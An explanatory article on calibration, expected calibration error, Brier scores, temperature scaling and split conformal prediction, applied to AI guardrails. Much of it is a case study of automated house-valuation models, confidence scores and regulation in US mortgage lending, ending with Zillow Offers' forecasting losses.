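# Calibrated uncertainty and error limits for approximate answers from AI systems

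## What calibration, error limits and guardrails mean

Many AI systems give approximate answers. People expect these answers to contain some error and judge them by how far they are from a true or reference answer. For example, a valuation model might value a house at 300,000 pounds that then sells for 312,000. A hospital model might predict four days in intensive care for a patient who stays five. A search tool might find most of the relevant documents, along with a few irrelevant ones. Anyone who relies on such a system has to know roughly how far off an answer may be, decide how much error is acceptable, and plan for answers that may be further off than that.

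These jobs are easy to confuse, partly because the results of the first two are both often written as "plus or minus something". Measurement specialists distinguish them, and their vocabulary is the easiest place to start.

### Uncertainty, tolerance and the rule that connects them

*Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) distinguishes coverage intervals from tolerance intervals. A coverage interval expresses what the laboratory knows about the true value from its measurement, while a tolerance interval contains the values that a requirement permits. The laboratory needs a decision rule to determine from these intervals whether the measured item meets the requirement. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (United Kingdom Accreditation Service, 2023) defines a decision rule as the "agreed process for making a conformity decision".

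One of the guide's examples is mercury in waste water. In a version with invented numbers, a permit allows up to 10 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory measures 8, with a 95 percent coverage interval from 5 to 11. The sample passes under what metrologists call simple acceptance, which only requires the measured value to lie below the limit. It fails under a form of guarded acceptance that requires the whole interval to lie below the limit.

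The same three parts appear when a lender uses a valuation model. The model estimates a house's value at 300,000, with a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 24,000 that describes how it has erred on past houses. The lender's tolerance is the error it can absorb, here 30,000, and it could have set this limit before any model existed. A guardrail connects the interval and the tolerance. It is a rule or mechanism that releases, withholds, changes or redirects an output before anyone uses it. Here it might release a valuation whose interval fits inside the tolerance and send every other house to a surveyor. If the lender cuts the tolerance to 15,000, fewer estimates will pass and more houses will go to the surveyor, but the model's estimates will be no more accurate.

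The OIML guide warns that statisticians use "tolerance interval" to mean something else. Using "tolerance" alone for the size of error that a user permits avoids the confusion.

### An error limit takes two numbers

A tolerance such as "within 10 percent of the sale price" is not enough to judge whether a system is good enough. Nearly every system sometimes misses by more than that, and the tolerance does not specify whether it may do so once in ten houses or once in ten thousand. An error limit therefore specifies both a size and a frequency, such as within 10 percent in at least 90 valuations out of 100.

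The error limit and the allowed miss rate both affect how systems rank. Suppose one valuation model is always wrong by 9 percent, and a second is wrong by 2 percent in 95 cases out of 100 and by 40 percent in the other five. Under a limit of "10 percent, with at most one miss in 100", the first model passes and the second fails. Under "5 percent, with at most one miss in 20", the results are reversed. Using average error instead would favour the second model, 3.9 percent against 9, but would not show that it badly overvalues or undervalues the lender's security for five houses in every hundred.

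The error rate also needs a defined set of cases. "One miss in ten" might refer to all houses, the houses in one district, or only the valuations that the lender used, and a system can meet the limit for one of these groups but not another. Chance also matters, because any check of the limit uses a finite sample. A careful guarantee therefore includes a failure probability, δ, which is the allowed chance that the whole procedure fails to deliver the limit. With δ = 0.05, the procedure delivers the promised error rate in at least 95% of repetitions on fresh samples.

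Some errors differ in kind but have no natural size. A quiz answer is either right or wrong, and a missed tumour has different consequences from a false alarm. For these errors, the first half of the limit specifies which kinds count, and the limit mainly restricts how often they may occur. The system then reports its uncertainty as a probability.

### Calibration and sharpness

The usual report for a right-or-wrong answer is a single number, the confidence: the system's stated probability that the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p:

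P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) shows why this is useful with the example of a system that reads eye scans. A doctor would probably act differently on a 30 percent chance of retinal disease than on a 0.1 percent chance, even though neither patient is likely to be ill. This works only if the percentages match how often such patients have the disease.

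Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer given at 0.8 confidence doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated. One in five such answers should be wrong. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with imaginary weather forecasters. Each day's outcome scatters around a centre that moves from day to day. An ideal forecaster knows the day's centre and issues a bell curve of variance 1 around it. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same wider bell curve, of variance 2, every day. Over 10,000 simulated days, both pass the standard check on their stated probabilities, but the ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are about 4.7.

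These two differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues use a more practical definition, counting a method as sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast such as the climate record. The 2007 paper recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a narrow interval that usually misses would mislead a lender or a doctor.

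### Twenty answers, scored three ways

Suppose a system answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, and seven are right. It gives the other ten with confidence 0.6, and six are right.

The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

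ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here the two confidence levels are the bins, and the result is ½ × |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. The stated confidences are off by ten percentage points on average, and all of that error comes from the first group.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The seven right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each, which makes 2.5. The six right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the four wrong ones 0.36 each, which makes 2.4. The total, 4.9, divided by twenty gives 0.245. This is a poor result, since a stated confidence of 0.5 in every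 answer would score 0.25.

A second system gives the same twenty answers and assigns each a confidence of 0.65. Thirteen of the twenty are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated on this sample, but its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A third system keeps the two groups separate and corrects the first group's confidence to 0.7.

| Stated confidences | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
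|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 0.65 throughout | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |

The calibration error cannot tell the last two rows apart. The Brier score can, and a line of algebra explains why. If a share q of the answers in a group is right and the system states p for all of them, the group's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is a penalty for miscalibration. It is zero when the system states p = q, and no other stated probability gives a better average score, so the score rewards honesty. The second term remains even then, but it shrinks as the answers in each group become more nearly all right or all wrong. A system lowers it by sorting its answers into groups with different success rates. Sorting lowers the score by only 0.0025 here because the two rates, 70 percent and 60 percent, are close. If they had been 95 percent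 and 35 percent, the overall rate would still have been 65 percent, but the score would have dropped to 0.1375.

Suppose a user sets a guardrail to release only answers with at least an 80 percent chance of being right. With the original confidences, it releases the first ten answers, three of which are wrong. With the corrected confidences, it releases none, as the user's rule requires.

Expected calibration error is convenient but can be misleading, because opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. If ten answers at 0.9 confidence were 70 percent right and ten at 0.6 were 80 percent right, a single wide bin would have an average confidence of 0.75, a success rate of 0.75 and no calibration error. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 in this example if the two groups are binned separately. Small samples can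 also mislead. A system that is right 90 percent of the time still gets seven or fewer answers right out of ten about 7 percent of the time, so ten answers are weak evidence of overconfidence. Real evaluations need hundreds or thousands of answers.

### Temperature scaling, a correction with one number

Modern classifiers often overstate their confidence. Guo and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on a range of standard datasets and found calibration errors typically between 4 and 10 percent. Their best-known case, a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, had an error of 16.5 percent. The simplest remedy they tried worked best on the image tasks.

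A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the method doesn't need the logits, since raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one has the same effect. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The top answer is the same for any T, so temperature scaling changes the system's confidence but not its accuracy.

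A developer chooses T using a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The developer picks the T that gives the true answers the highest likelihood. This is the T that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the scaled model gives to the true answer. Fitting this one number takes a fraction of a second, and it cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. A more flexible correction, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the same network's error to 25.5 percent because it had far too many parameters for the calibration data.

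Assuming each question had two options, the best temperature for the twenty answers above is about 2.4. It lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.71 and one of 0.6 to 0.54. The calibration error falls from 0.10 to about 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.227. That is most of the available gain, but the second group, which was already well calibrated, is now slightly underconfident because the same temperature applies to both groups.

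A worse failure occurs when the classifier gets every calibration case right, because the fit then drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 100 percent. Mattei and Loureiro note that this usually happens because the calibration set is too small, and that the procedure then makes overconfidence worse. They suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that the correction can only lower confidence.

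Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox. It is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Chat models use the same formula, with a temperature setting that controls how varied the text is. People choose that setting by preference, whereas calibration fits the temperature to labelled outcomes.

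### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities without guaranteeing anything about the result. It also doesn't apply directly to an estimate such as a house price, which is naturally reported as an interval. Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors and comes with a guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the split version, which works as follows for a 90 percent target and 99 calibration cases.

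1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data and keep the other part, the 99 cases, out of its reach.
2. Run the model on each of the 99 cases and record the absolute error, the distance between prediction and truth.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. (Round up if the result is not a whole number.)
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that 90th smallest error.

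If the 90th smallest error is 24,000 pounds, a house that the model puts at 300,000 gets the interval from 276,000 to 324,000.

The "+ 1" in step 3 stands for the new case, and the whole proof hangs on it. Put the new case's error, which nobody knows yet, in line with the other 99. If the new case is of a piece with the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the line. It lands in one of the first 90 places with probability 90/100, and those are exactly the outcomes in which the interval contains the truth. In general, for an allowed miss rate α,

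P(true answer lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The argument does not require an accurate model. A bad model has large calibration errors and so gets wide intervals, which may be useless but still contain the truth as often as promised. A 90 percent target needs at least nine calibration cases, and with exactly nine the interval uses the largest error. With eight, the required rank is still nine, so no such error exists and the only valid interval is infinite.

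The argument depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that shuffling them all together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. So are cases from a random split of a single archive, which is why methods look good in papers. Last year's house sales and tomorrow's valuation may well not be. When the cases in use differ from those in the calibration set (a distribution shift), the guarantee no longer holds, often with no visible sign. Rudner and Toner write that the standard assumptions of conformal prediction would not hold in any of the applications they discuss where models tend to fail.

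Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed coverage is an average over two things, the first of which is the cases. Intervals with 90 percent coverage overall may contain the true value for 97 percent of terraced houses but only 60 percent of farmhouses, if farmhouses are rare enough. The basic procedure makes such differences likely because it gives every house an interval of the same width. No method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every possible set of features with finite intervals unless it makes further assumptions about the data.

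The coverage also holds only on average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, and need not hold for the one actually drawn, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains. With 99 independent cases and the 90th smallest error as the limit, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and a little under half of all sets deliver less than 90 percent. A user who wants assurance about the set actually drawn needs a two-level guarantee, which states the target coverage and the confidence that this set delivers it. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that it doesn't. Using the 95th smallest error instead gives at least 90 percent coverage for about 97 in 100 calibration sets, which is enough for δ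 = 0.05 but widens the interval.

The user must also fix the target level in advance. A user who runs the procedure at 95 percent, finds the intervals too wide to be useful, and settles for 85 has chosen the level based on the intervals. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, warn that the standard guarantee no longer holds in this case, and they propose a method for it.

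Step 2 uses the absolute error, but any score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits will work. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. One popular score divides the error by the model's estimate of how hard the case is, so harder cases get wider intervals. When the answers are labels, the method returns the set of labels whose scores fall below the threshold. For a scan, the result might be "benign" alone or "benign or malignant", and the larger set indicates more doubt.

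### Answer, abstain or fall back

Intervals and sets of varying size invite an obvious guardrail, which is to use the confident answers and do something else with the rest. This is selective prediction. The system answers when its confidence is high enough or its interval narrow enough. Otherwise it abstains, or it hands the case to a fallback, a slower, costlier or more reliable source. Guo and colleagues mention a self-driving car that leans on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that passes doubtful cases to human doctors. (Writers on selective prediction often call the share of cases answered "coverage". That share is better called the answer rate, since coverage already means how often an interval contains the truth.)

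Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 100 and a fallback that is always right incurs a loss of 20. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 20 percent, so the confidence threshold is 0.8. In the earlier example of twenty answers, the overconfident system gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, but three of them are wrong. Because of this miscalibration, it answers at an average loss of 30 when the fallback's loss would be 20. If the fallback's loss rises to 35, the threshold falls to 0.65. The corrected system then answers its 0.7 group at an average loss of 30 and sends its 0.6 group to the fallback, for an average loss of 32.5 per question overall. The system that assigns 0.65 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. All twenty are exactly at the threshold, so its average loss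 is 35 whether it answers or uses the fallback.

Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the labels a classifier knows, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". In Rudner and Toner's example, a zip-code reader has to label a squashed bug on the envelope as some digit. A rule that abstains at low confidence will catch such an input only if the probabilities happen to be spread across several digits.

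### When releasing the narrow intervals breaks the promise

Releasing only some intervals can raise the error rate users see, even when the system meets its overall target. Suppose a system issues 1,000 intervals at a 90 percent target, and 900 contain the truth. Of the 1,000 intervals, 200 are narrow, and the guardrail releases only those. The guarantee does not ensure that the 100 misses are spread evenly. If 70 percent of the narrow intervals and 95 percent of the wide ones contain the truth, the total is 140 + 760 = 900, which meets the target, but 30 percent of the released intervals miss the truth.

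An interval can be narrow because the case is easy or because the model has underestimated its difficulty. Selecting for narrow intervals picks up both kinds, and the misses are in the second.

Jin and Ren (2024, *Confidence on the Focal*) tested the rule on hospital records. They predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, calibrating on 3,000 stays and building intervals for another 2,000 with a score that adjusts the width to the estimated difficulty of each case. They then kept only the intervals no more than five days wide, as a hospital might if it wanted staff to review only the uncertain cases. Over 500 repetitions, the intervals they kept could contain the true length of stay less often than the nominal rate. An earlier drug-discovery analysis that they cite found a larger discrepancy. At a nominal miss rate of 1 percent, more than 30 percent of the prediction sets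 that contained only "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, were wrong.

Selection can make coverage too low or too high. When Jin and Ren selected the drug candidates with the highest or lowest predicted activity, ordinary conformal sets covered too little at one end and too much at the other, and using a different score reversed the pattern. No simple rule, such as adding a few points to the coverage target, is therefore safe. Somebody has to measure coverage among the released answers or use a method designed to ensure it.

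To account for the guardrail's selection, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe computing the threshold only from calibration cases that the same rule would have selected. If the guardrail releases intervals only for houses with a predicted price above 500,000, the calibration errors should come only from such houses too. The released intervals then have the promised coverage, provided the cases are exchangeable and the rule ignores their order. Selecting by interval width is harder because the widths depend on the calibration outcomes. Jin and Ren's method handles this by keeping only the calibration cases that would have been selected if they had been in the new case's place. On the intensive-care data, the method restored coverage by making the intervals longer.

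An interval may therefore be under five days when it passes the guardrail and over five days after the repair. The repair also reduces the calibration data. If the guardrail passes one case in ten, a calibration set of 99 shrinks to about ten, and a 90 percent interval must then use the largest error among them. If only eight remain, the interval is infinite. A stricter guardrail therefore requires more labelled cases before a developer can promise anything about the answers that pass it.

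## House-price estimates in mortgage lending

Mortgage lenders use automated valuation models (AVMs) to check that a house is worth enough to cover a loan, often when an owner refinances or borrows more against the property. An AVM estimate takes seconds and costs less than a human appraisal. Lenders also have a steady supply of labelled cases, because every house sale provides a price to compare with any earlier estimate.

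Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors, are two of the largest users of automated valuation models (AVMs) in the United States. Freddie Mac's own AVM, Home Value Explorer, combines a repeat-sales model, which follows the prices of houses that have sold more than once, with a hedonic model, which prices a house from features such as floor area and location. According to Freddie Mac's product sheet *Home Value Explorer* (2022), the model returns a value for about 85 percent of the properties that users submit and no value for the rest.

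### The forecast standard deviation

The product sheet includes a sample report on a house in Durham, North Carolina. The point value is $389,041, with a low value of $339,232 and a high value of $446,143. The report also lists the letter M, for medium confidence, and an "FSD" of 0.14.

*Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon, then Freddie Mac's director of collateral modelling, defines the forecast standard deviation (FSD) as the expected proportional standard deviation of an estimate around the later sale price. If errors follow a normal curve, about 68 percent of sale prices fall within one FSD of the estimate and about 95 percent within two. Because FSD is proportional, a lender can use it to compare the uncertainty of estimates for a $100,000 house and a $300,000 one.

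The Durham figures fit this definition. The high value is 14.7 percent above the point value, and the point value is 14.7 percent above the low value. Each gap is 0.137 on a logarithmic scale, which rounds to the reported 0.14. The range therefore covers one standard deviation on each side, so about one sale in three should fall outside it. A reader who took "low" and "high" for outer limits would greatly underestimate the possible error, since a 90 percent range for this house runs from about $311,000 to $487,000.

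The FSD is itself a prediction. According to Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a vendor's glossary, developers usually start with the spread of possible values that the model found for a house. They measure how well that spread tracked actual errors in the past, then fit a second model to predict the error. Gordon warns that some vendors instead quote a standard deviation that measures how well the model's coefficients fitted the data during development. That number can look reassuring without describing how far new estimates will be from sale prices.

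### What "high confidence" means as a probability

Many lenders see only a confidence label. Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data through the LPA Feedback Certificate* (2023) defines the company's labels as high for a forecast standard deviation (FSD) up to 0.130, medium from 0.131 to 0.200, and low from 0.201 to 0.400.

To turn an FSD into the chance of meeting a tolerance, assume that the errors are normal and centred on zero. For a tolerance of 10 percent,

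P(within 10 percent) = 2Φ(0.10 ÷ FSD) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the edge of Freddie Mac's high band, 0.10 ÷ 0.13 is 0.77 standard deviations, and the chance is about 56 percent. At the edge of the medium band it is about 38 percent. A lender that wanted a 90 percent chance would need an FSD of about 0.06, less than half of what the label "high" allows.

Some vendors convert the FSD into a percentage in a way that hides this. HouseCanary's *how are Confidence Scores and forecast standard deviation values related?* explains that the company subtracts the FSD from one, so an FSD of 0.12 becomes a confidence score of 88 percent. HouseCanary doesn't call this a probability, but readers could easily mistake a percentage labelled "confidence" for one. With an FSD of 0.12, the chance that the price is within 10 percent of the estimate is about 60 percent. An 88 percent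 chance would require a tolerance of about 19 percent.

| FSD | Chance of being within 10 percent | One minus FSD | Freddie Mac's band | HouseCanary's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 90% | 94% | High | High |
| 0.12 | 60% | 88% | High | High |
| 0.13 | 56% | 87% | High | High |
| 0.14 | 52% | 86% | Medium | High |
| 0.20 | 38% | 80% | Medium | Medium |
| 0.25 | 31% | 75% | Low | Medium |
| 0.40 | 20% | 60% | Low | Low |

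The two percentages agree at an FSD of about 0.05, then diverge quickly as the FSD rises. The bands also differ. HouseCanary's high band extends to an FSD of 0.15 and its medium band to 0.30. The Durham house would move from medium to high if its owner's lender changed vendors, even with the same FSD from both models.

All of these conversions depend on the normal curve, and house-price errors may not follow it. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 for nine houses in ten and 0.335 for the rest, perhaps because those houses are unusual or in bad repair. The overall standard deviation is still 0.13. But about 73 percent of the estimates are within 10 percent of the price, compared with 56 percent under the normal curve, and about 2 percent are off by more than 40 percent, compared with 0.2 percent. So the conversion can overstate how often ordinary misses occur and greatly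 understate how often very large ones do. A good model would report different FSDs for the two kinds of house, if it could tell them apart.

### How much error a loan can absorb

The error a lender can tolerate depends on the size of the loan, so a fixed 10 percent tolerance doesn't suit every case. If a lender lends 80 percent of the estimated value, the house covers the debt (ignoring costs and later price changes) unless the true price is more than 20 percent below the estimate. Under the normal assumption, the chance of such a shortfall is about 6 percent at an FSD of 0.13 and 16 percent at 0.20. For a loan of 60 percent of the estimate, the chances fall to about 0.1 and 2 percent. A lender may therefore be able to rely on a medium-confidence estimate for a small loan but need more than a high-confidence one for a loan close to the full value.

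Underestimates don't cause this kind of loss, though they may prevent the borrower from getting a loan or a better rate. Gordon argues that lenders should work with the FSD for this reason. Unlike a label such as "high" or "B", it lets them calculate the probability and likely size of a shortfall, and then compare the costs of different valuation policies.

### The Common Confidence Score

Lenders that buy estimates from several vendors have had to interpret several confidence scales. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, gives the example of three vendors that score the same house as "92", "B" and "High". In August 2023, AVMetrics, a firm that tests automated valuation models (AVMs), had asked US regulators for a universal confidence score, standard reporting and certification.

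The industry eventually supplied the score when MISMO, the Mortgage Industry Standards Maintenance Organization, released its Common Confidence Score on 21 August 2025. Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026) defines the score, in its simplest form, as the probability that the AVM's value is within 10 percent of the true market value. The model's developer computes the score for each valuation.

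The 10 percent tolerance comes from a measure AVM testers already used. PP10, or P10, is the share of a model's valuations that fall within 10 percent of the benchmark. MISMO's new score applies the same tolerance to a single house. It fixes the size of the allowed error, and users decide how often they can accept a larger one. One investor might buy only loans with scores above 90, and another might accept 70 at a lower price. These limits can be compared because they use the same score.

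MISMO published the standard in August 2025 as a "Candidate Recommendation", the stage before final approval. The standard reached recommendation status, the final stage, on 21 April 2026. MISMO (2026) named six organisations that had implemented it: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros Real Estate Solutions. Vendors also helped to write it. The working group's two co-chairs came from Clear Capital and the bank JPMorganChase, and its vice-chair came from Veros.

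Jonathan Kearns, a MISMO vice-president, told Dohnert that the complexity of the FSD had hindered its adoption and that lenders could use the new score in its place. The new score is clearer, since nobody has to know what a standard deviation is to understand "85 percent within 10 percent", but it gives less information. A score of 73 percent could describe a model with normally distributed errors and an FSD of about 0.09, or the model above that misses by more than 40 percent on one house in fifty. The score also treats a 15 percent overvaluation and a 15 percent undervaluation alike. A lender deciding on an 80 percent loan still needs something like the FSD, and preferably the model's record of large overvaluations.

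### Testing the scores

A common definition doesn't make a vendor's scores correct. In its announcement of the score, Veros urged users to verify that a vendor's output meets MISMO's definition before relying on it.

Gordon's instructions for testing an FSD carry over almost unchanged. The lender takes sales that are still in progress or too recent to appear in public records, such as loans that closed in the last 30 days. Otherwise the model's data may already include the price it is supposed to predict. The lender then sets a range of one FSD either side of each house's estimate and counts how many sale prices fall inside, which should be about 68 percent. Ranges of 1.28 and 1.65 FSDs either side should contain about 80 and 90 percent. Because each range is based on that house's own FSD, the lender can pool houses with very different FSDs in one test.

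To check the Common Confidence Score, the lender would group valuations by score and compare each group's average score with the percentage of sale prices within 10 percent of the valuation. Suppose 400 valuations have an average score of 85. If the scores are accurate, about 340 sale prices should be within 10 percent, and the share should usually fall between 81.5 and 88.5 percent. If only 300 are, the scores are too high. With 50 valuations, the range widens to roughly 75 to 95 percent, so a small lender might need years of loans to detect the same fault.

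A vendor could pass this test by giving every house the model's average success rate, so the lender should also compare vendors' Brier scores on the same houses. If the lender plans to accept only valuations with confidence scores above some threshold, it should test those valuations separately.

Market value cannot be observed directly, so tests must use the sale price instead. When a lender has only appraisals for comparison, Gordon expects a weaker match, with model values averaging slightly below the appraised ones. Houses for sale may also be easier to value than houses being refinanced, particularly if the model uses the asking price. A refinancing has no asking price, and no sale follows to measure the error against.

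### A US rule without a number

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has governed AVMs that lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home. Six agencies wrote it to implement a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. As the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) sets out, institutions must maintain policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to

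- give a "high level of confidence" in the estimates,
- keep people from manipulating the data,
- try to prevent conflicts of interest,
- make sure that someone tests and reviews random samples, and
- obey the laws against discrimination.

The rule covers decisions to grant or change a mortgage and certain decisions about securities. It doesn't cover the monitoring of existing loans or the use of AVMs by licensed appraisers. It also doesn't define "a high level of confidence" in FSDs or any other unit, so its text doesn't settle whether a lender could accept every estimate in Freddie Mac's high band, where the chance of being within 10 percent can be as low as 56 percent.

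The agencies gave several reasons for leaving the controls to institutions. Lenders differ in size, business and appetite for risk, and they use AVMs for different kinds of transactions. The technology is changing quickly, and the agencies expected detailed requirements to become unmanageable. They also wanted to limit compliance costs, pointed to existing guidance on models and outside vendors, and noted that the statute did not require them to prescribe standards. Most of the roughly 50 commenters supported this approach.

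A minority of commenters wanted firmer requirements. One argued that community banks might prefer clear and simple instructions, and another that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large. Others asked for standards on testing and confidence that would determine whether an AVM suited a particular transaction. Two proposed standardizing some reporting and testing and leaving the rest flexible.

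Small lenders objected that the rule makes them responsible for models whose data and algorithms they cannot see, from vendors over which they have little bargaining power. One commenter proposed exempting loans of up to $400,000 that a lender keeps on its own books, accepting third-party certificates, or creating a safe harbour for small lenders. The agencies declined, noting that the statute contains no exemptions or safe harbours. They did concede that a lender need not test a model itself if it has suitable procedures for judging whether the vendor's testing is sufficient, though it should not simply take the vendor's word.

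The agencies' reasons are good arguments against a single error limit, since the loan arithmetic above shows that the same FSD can be safe for a loan of 60 percent of a house's value and risky for one of 80 percent. They are much weaker arguments against a common way of reporting uncertainty, because every lender could still choose its own limit. The agencies replied that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs, but they also recognised that standard-setting bodies and independent testers could help lenders comply.

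MISMO took on that part of the work. Kearns told Dohnert that the industry should guide the regulator because the AVM vendors were the experts. MISMO (2025) described its standard as encouraging "preventive self-regulation" ahead of future enforcement. Regulators and state attorneys general can enforce the duty to have controls. However, the 10 percent tolerance remains a convention, and any minimum score must be set by a lender's policy or an investor's contract.

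### When confidence is low

A lender that rejects an estimate often tries another model first. Many lenders use a cascade, a set of rules that determines which AVM to consult and which to try next if the first returns no value or an estimate with too little confidence. AVMetrics, which sells a ranking of models for this purpose, told the Federal Housing Finance Agency that using such a ranking produces fewer missing values and fewer overvaluations. AVMetrics has a commercial interest in that claim, but the idea is sound where different models do better in different areas, such as rural counties and cities.

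A cascade can also favor overconfident models. If the rule takes whichever model reports the highest score, a vendor that inflates its scores by ten points will have its estimates chosen more often, and its errors will affect more loans. This inflation was hard to notice when vendors' scales weren't comparable. The Common Confidence Score makes it easier to test for, but only for lenders that check scores against sale prices.

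After the models have run, a licensed appraiser values the house or, depending on the loan, someone prepares a less formal evaluation, possibly with an AVM's help. A visit supplies facts that adjusting the confidence score cannot. Home Value Explorer, for example, assumes that a house is in average condition and has average appeal to buyers. If the roof is failing and no database records it, the model may report a narrow range around the wrong price.

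Appraisers make errors too, and Freddie Mac promotes its AVM partly as a way to spot inflated appraisals. Lenders can thus use the model and its fallback, the appraisal, to check each other.

When a lender intends to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, it submits to that company the contract price for a purchase, or its own estimate of the home's value for a refinancing. The company's models, which may include an AVM, then assess whether that figure is acceptable. If it meets the company's risk thresholds, the company offers to waive the appraisal. The federal rule makes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responsible for the quality of these models because the companies, not the lender, use them to decide whether to waive the appraisal. Many commenters said lenders would find it very difficult to check the models, partly because the two companies treat their data and testing as proprietary.

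Lenders have more reason to use waivers and accept less certain estimates when a shortage of appraisers makes appraisals slower and more expensive. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) described an ageing and shrinking pool of appraisers ahead of a new reporting format that was to become mandatory on 2 November 2026. Two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid the delays and higher fees of 2022.

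### Zillow Offers

The best-known failure of house-price prediction happened outside mortgage lending. In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started a business called Zillow Offers to buy, renovate and resell houses. In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

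In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) attributed the closure to the difficulty of forecasting prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that prices were far less predictable than the company had expected and that further growth would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". The company wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had committed to buy at the old prices but had not yet bought.

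Forecast error caused much of the loss. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter of 2021, and the write-down made up 72 percent of that. The other $118 million had other causes. The division had already lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020 and $118 million in the first half of 2021. Bad forecasts increased its losses beyond what the company would accept.

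Capacity also mattered. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the quarter but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its revenue fell short of its forecast, which it attributed mainly to limits on how fast it could renovate and resell houses. These delays probably made forecasting harder, because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead when houses took longer to sell. An AVM in a mortgage application estimates roughly what a house would sell for now, but Zillow had to predict future prices, and it found them too hard to forecast more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

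Spread over all 9,680 purchases, the write-down comes to about $31,000 a house. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average overpayment was around 8 percent. If the whole write-down applied to those 7,000 houses, the average was about 11 percent. Either way, the typical error was close to the tolerance within which the mortgage industry counts an estimate as accurate.

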